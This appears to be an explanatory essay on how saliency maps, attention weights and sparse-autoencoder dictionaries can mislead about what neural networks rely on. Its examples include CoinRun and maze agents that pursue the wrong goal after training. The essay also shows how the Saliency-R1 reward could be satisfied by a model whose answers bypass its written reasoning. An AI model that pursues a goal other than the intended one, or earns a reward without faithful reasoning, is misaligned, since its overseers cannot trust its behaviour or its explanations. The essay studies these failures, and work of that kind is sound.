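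Two agents could play a platform game in which a coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. The first heads for the coin wherever it is, while the second always runs right and uses the coin only to time its last jump. On ordinary levels, both agents collect the coin, and a faithful map highlights it for both. If the coin is behind the starting point, the first agent turns back and the second still runs right. A map from an ordinary level can't show which agent we have.

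### Maps for actions and expected rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a frame of the game, takes an action and sometimes earns a reward. Training makes rewarding actions more likely. Many agents are actor-critic networks, which have two outputs. The actor, or policy, assigns a logit to each possible action. The critic outputs one number, the value, which estimates future reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

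A saliency map can explain either output. Besides the gradient, a common choice is the blur method that Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2017. It blurs a small patch of the frame and measures how much the outputs change:

S_policy = ½ · Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

S_value = ½ · (V − V′)²

Here zₐ is the logit of action a, V is the value, and the dashes mark the outputs for the blurred frame. Suppose blurring a patch lowers the logit for "left" from 2 to 1, raises the one for "right" from 1 to 2, and leaves the one for "jump" unchanged. The patch's policy saliency is ½ · (1 + 1) = 1. If blurring instead raises all three logits by 1, the saliency is 1.5, even though the action probabilities don't change. Squaring also removes the sign, so the map doesn't show whether the patch makes an action more or less likely.

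Both maps describe a single frame, but an agent's goal becomes apparent over a whole sequence of actions. Inferring a goal from either map therefore requires an assumption about what the agent would do next.

### Testing Atari maps by editing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that 11 papers made 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as a claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

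Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each reading of a saliency map into a prediction of the form "if these objects are salient, the agent has learned this representation, which leads to that behaviour". They tested three such predictions with ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets an experimenter set object positions and other details. The game then draws the frame as usual, so the agent sees no blurred or masked pixels.

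In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so the ball gets behind them. The agent's saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which suggests the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel in another place should be about as bright. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

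The tunnel's location therefore affected how bright it was on the saliency map, which undermines the inference from the map. This result is weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because the test measured saliency and not play. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides but process them differently. To test whether the agent aims at tunnels, one could move the tunnel and compare how often the ball enters it with how often it would by chance.

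The second game, Amidar, is similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, and the researchers considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it might use the score to look up the next move in a memorised route, which would work because the game is deterministic. They changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero periodically, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000.

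All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. The agent therefore did rely on the score display, as the map indicated. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course whatever the researchers did to the display, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map didn't show how the agent used the score.

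The third prediction came from watching the game with the saliency maps drawn on top, where enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player. In 1,000 frames, the clearest sign was a correlation of −0.28 between distance and saliency for one of the five enemies. (The paper also lists −0.298 for another enemy, but the p-value of 0.35 beside it fits −0.030.) When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, and none differed reliably from zero, so the impression was mostly wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, but can't explain it on their own.

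### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels of a platform game called CoinRun. The agent started on the left, had to avoid enemies and buzzsaws, and earned its only reward by reaching a coin, which was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

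Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing the values it gave to 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then mapped the size of the value's gradient, ignoring its sign because signs were hard to interpret. For example, a buzzsaw might appear to raise the value. In these maps, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin, and enemies and buzzsaws were sometimes bright too.

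They say the maps alone show only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, which might still have mattered somewhat. Only the comparison with and without the coin showed that the coin had a negligible effect on the value.

The actor had learned to move right, although the critic had learned to value the wall. Someone who trusted both results might therefore have mistaken the wall for the agent's goal. The researchers tested whether it was by making the end wall permeable. An agent with that goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's value was highest just before it. Even a perfectly faithful map of the critic would have shown the wrong goal for the agent.

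The bright wall in the value maps could have been a useful warning before anyone moved the coin. A coarse heatmap might have missed it, because the coin and the wall are next to each other on ordinary levels. A map of the policy has a different problem because "right" isn't a place in the frame. If an agent's preference for moving right hardly depends on what the frame shows, the gradient is close to zero except around obstacles that call for a jump. The coin would then be dark on the map, but a saturated output could also make it dark.

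The agent's owner could have followed up by deleting the coin from ordinary levels. Unlike most searches for a shortcut, this doesn't require guessing what the shortcut is, because the intended goal, the coin, is already known. If the agent runs to the end just as well without the coin, the owner has good reason to test it with the coin moved elsewhere. Deleting the coin can't replace that test, because an agent drawn to both the coin and the wall might behave much the same without the coin, and an agent that uses the coin to time a jump would react to its removal even if the coin weren't its goal.

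Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used attribution to study a CoinRun agent in more depth. The network sometimes responded to a feature that wasn't in the frame, which explained some errors in its value estimates, but these responses were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. They also edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to certain hazards, and confirmed the effect by checking which hazards made the edited agents fail. This is much stronger evidence than a map, because the analysis led to an edit with a predictable effect on play. However, the evidence is about how the agent handles hazards, which can be the same whether it is heading for the coin or for the end of the level.

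Hilton and colleagues also suggest that agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more diverse. Which features vary also matters for identifying an agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels, but the coin's position relative to the end never changed. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Grad-CAM and LRP to five kinds of CoinRun agent, each of which played only ten levels, so an agent may have memorised a sequence of moves. And if the coin is always beside the end wall, as in the standard game, maps from those levels can't show whether an agent's goal is to reach the coin or the end of the level.

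### What mazes show about goals

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. When they trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner and then moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Even a map that perfectly highlighted the yellow line in the training mazes might not have helped anyone predict this choice, because the same pixels carry both the colour and the shape.

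One network was trained to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. One channel in its last convolutional layer was highly active when the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel often responded to the path to the top right corner instead, and the mouse still nearly always went up when the channel was highly active. Setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. Changing the channel's activity showed that it influences where the mouse goes, which a saliency map of the maze couldn't have shown.

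Goals can also be measured without looking inside the network. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair. They summarised an agent's preferences by giving each object a score, so that

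P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B's score is also 1 higher than C's, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. The agents' training didn't involve such choices, so they might not have been this consistent. Yet scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which option the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

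Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, unlike in the experiment with the yellow line, so a general rule about networks would have poorly predicted the choices of the agent in that experiment. Agents with two targets kept some preference for features of the first. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, again without saliency maps. Someone with a single agent can use the first part of their method by putting the agent in environments where the possible goals are in different places.

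### Attention weights and attention rollout

Transformers seem to come with a saliency map built in. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens, in proportions called attention weights. For token i:

αᵢₚ = softmaxₚ( qᵢ · kₚ / √d )

oᵢ = Σₚ αᵢₚ · vₚ

The network computes the vectors q, k and v from the tokens, and d is the length of q and k. The weights αᵢₚ are positive and add up to one, and each gives the proportion of vₚ that goes into the mixture. A weight alone doesn't measure the importance of token p, which also depends on what vₚ contains. For example, a network classifying a film review might give "the" a weight of 0.9 and "dull" a weight of 0.1. If the full vector for "the" would raise the "negative" score by 0.1 and the one for "dull" would raise it by 5, then "the"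 contributes 0.09 and "dull" contributes 0.5, more than five times as much despite its smaller weight.

Depth adds a second complication. After the first layer, the position that held "dull" contains a mixture of several words, so a weight in a later layer no longer belongs to one word. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), traces the mixtures back to the input:

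Ãₗ = ½ · (Aₗ + I)

R = Ã_L · … · Ã₂ · Ã₁

Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units (heads). The identity matrix I represents the connections that carry each token's content past the attention step. In an example with two tokens and two layers, the second token gives the first a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.4 in layer 2, while the first attends only to itself. Averaging with I halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves the second token a weight of 0.8 on itself in layer 2. The first token's share of the second token's final mixture is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, more than its original weight of 0.4 in the last layer.

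Attention rollout corrects for the mixing of tokens but leaves out the value vectors. It also gives the same map for every class, so it can't show why the network produced one answer rather than another.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace started a dispute in 2019 with their paper *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. Shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little. For many texts, they also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, neither can be taken as the reason for it.

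Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, after training, so no actual network had produced them. They also replaced the attention weights with equal ones and found that accuracy barely fell on some of the datasets. Attention wasn't needed for those tasks, so nobody should expect it to explain the predictions there.

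They then trained whole networks to copy the original network's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from its own. To test whether the weights contained useful information, they gave each set to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this network more than the alternatives did, so the original weights did carry information about which words mattered for the task.

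Both sets of results can be correct. A recurrent network spreads information between neighbouring words before the attention layer, so moving attention from "dull" to the next word may change little even if the network depends on "dull". Jain and Wallace's experiments show that attention weights aren't the only possible account of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's show that they aren't arbitrary. Neither paper shows that the weights are a faithful map of what the network relies on. A later experiment by Ferreira and colleagues gives reason for caution, because their mild penalty made a transformer's attention weights far more plausible without much change in what the network seemed to rely on.

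*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with other methods on one transformer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers questions about images. The deletion and insertion tests measured the probability the model still assigned to its original caption. The table scales the results so that the full image scores 100 and a blank image scores 0.

| Method | After removing the top 30% (lower is better) | With only the top 30% (higher is better) |
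|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| LRP adapted to attention | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Direct contribution | 50.3 | 45.2 |

The last method, Gong and colleagues' own, multiplies each attention weight by what the corresponding vector adds to the logit of the next word, which is the correction needed in the "dull" example. It counts only a patch's direct contributions, not its effects through other tokens. Raw attention did much worse than the methods that account for content. The test has no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much better than chance raw attention is.

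### Rewarding a model for its saliency maps

Gong and colleagues built this method to use it in training. Their models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and the researchers wanted that reasoning to depend on the relevant part of the image. They therefore draw a map that follows the attention weights from the image to the reasoning, and from there to the answer:

A(image → answer) = A(image → reasoning) · A(reasoning → answer)

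Suppose a patch has weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for two words of the reasoning, and these words have weights of 0.2 and 0.6 for the answer. The patch's combined weight is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.16. The method uses this weight instead of the ordinary one to calculate the patch's contribution.

One reward is the share of the map that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant region. Correct answers and the right format also earn rewards. The model generates eight responses to each of 8,080 training questions, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

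Before this training, 19.3% of the map was inside the box on test questions for the 7B model. Training on about 270,000 worked examples raised this share to 23.7%, rewards for correct answers and the right format raised it to 25.3%, and adding the saliency reward raised it to 30.1%. The saliency reward accounts for a little under half of the total rise. It also raised the average score on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points compared with training on only the other two rewards. More than half of this gain came from SalBench, a benchmark that involves finding the odd one out in a picture. Training on the saliency reward alone, without checking any answers, scored only 0.6 points lower than the full method.

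These are good results for the training method, but they don't show that the model actually uses its written reasoning to reach the answer. The map includes only the image's influence through the reasoning, so it leaves out any direct influence on the answer. Gong and colleagues expect a model that bypasses its reasoning to get a low reward. But the reward is the fraction of saliency inside the box, which doesn't depend on the total. If 8 of 10 units of saliency are inside the box, the reward is 0.8. If the flow through the reasoning shrinks to a tenth, 0.8 of 1 unit is inside the box, and the reward is still 0.8.

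### What the noise test establishes

Training with a saliency reward, like training with a penalty on maps, needs an independent check. Gong and colleagues added random noise to either the relevant region, the foreground, or the rest of the image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the drop from clean images in brackets. The assignment of the published figures to columns assumes that stronger noise does more harm.

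| Model | Clean | Foreground, mild noise | Foreground, strong noise | Background, mild noise | Background, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.8 | 60.8 (10.0) | 50.5 (20.3) | 63.9 (6.9) | 55.4 (15.4) |
| Saliency-R1 | 74.4 | 58.0 (16.4) | 48.9 (25.5) | 66.4 (8.0) | 59.0 (15.4) |

Noise in the foreground hurt the trained model more than the original, which is good evidence that the trained model's answers depend more on that region. The paper also states that noise in the background hurt the trained model less, but these figures don't support that. The trained model lost slightly more performance than the original under mild background noise and the same amount under strong noise. It seems to rely more on the foreground than the original does, without relying less on the background. The background result matters more to someone worried about a shortcut there.

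The test compares the trained model only with the original one. Training also included worked examples and rewards for correct answers, either of which could have increased the model's reliance on the foreground. The model trained without the saliency reward would have been a better comparison.

Adding noise to the image also can't test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, since the noise may affect the answer either directly or through the reasoning. A more informative experiment would be to keep the image and edit the reasoning, for example by changing "a camera" to "a phone" throughout, and check whether the answer changes to match. If it rarely does, the reasoning has little influence on the answer, even if its map matches the box well.

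### Explaining internal features after a shift

If pixels and attention weights say too little about how a network reaches its output, an alternative is to explain its internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a layer's activations h as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

ĥ = W · z + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, z contains the features' strengths, most of which are zero, and b is a constant. A transcoder has the same form but predicts a layer's output from its input. Researchers can switch off a feature and see how the model's output changes. But the dictionary comes from familiar data, so it may describe the network poorly on shifted inputs.

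Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this problem by what they call the faithfulness gap:

Δ = ‖ Π_shifted − Π_dictionary ‖

Π_shifted projects onto the few directions that contain most of the activity on shifted data, and Π_dictionary projects onto the main directions of the dictionary. If each has one direction and the angle between them is θ, the gap Δ is √2 · sin θ, which is 0 when the directions coincide, 1 at 45 degrees and about 1.41 at right angles. If the activations have an average squared size of 4 along their main direction and 1 across it, the best single direction loses 1, while a dictionary direction 45 degrees off loses 2.5, an extra loss of 1.5. Lim and colleagues prove that the extra loss always lies between two multiples of Δ².

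In a small artificial network, both the gap and the dictionary's reconstruction error grew steadily as the researchers made the shift more severe. They also developed a correction that rotates the dictionary towards the directions active on the new data and then refits it, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations. The correction changes only the features' directions, not their strengths.

They tested the correction on language models, using newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to provoke made-up answers. Their main measure was comprehensiveness, defined here as the normalised fall in the model's output after removing the 32 most important features. The correction raised comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.96 for a GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts designed to provoke made-up answers, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for a sparse autoencoder on the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

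These comparisons use shifted text for every method, so they show that a correction helps but not how much the shift had reduced faithfulness. The gap is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because a dictionary can cover the right directions overall and still assign the wrong ones to individual features. On the same GPT-2 test, rotating the dictionary without refitting it reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The full correction left a gap of 1.59 and had the best score.

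The correction can reverse an explanation. For a prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", Lim and colleagues added up how much three features favoured nationality words over other words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary, so the features seemed to count against a nationality, but it was +1.39 with the corrected dictionary, although GPT-2 itself had not changed.
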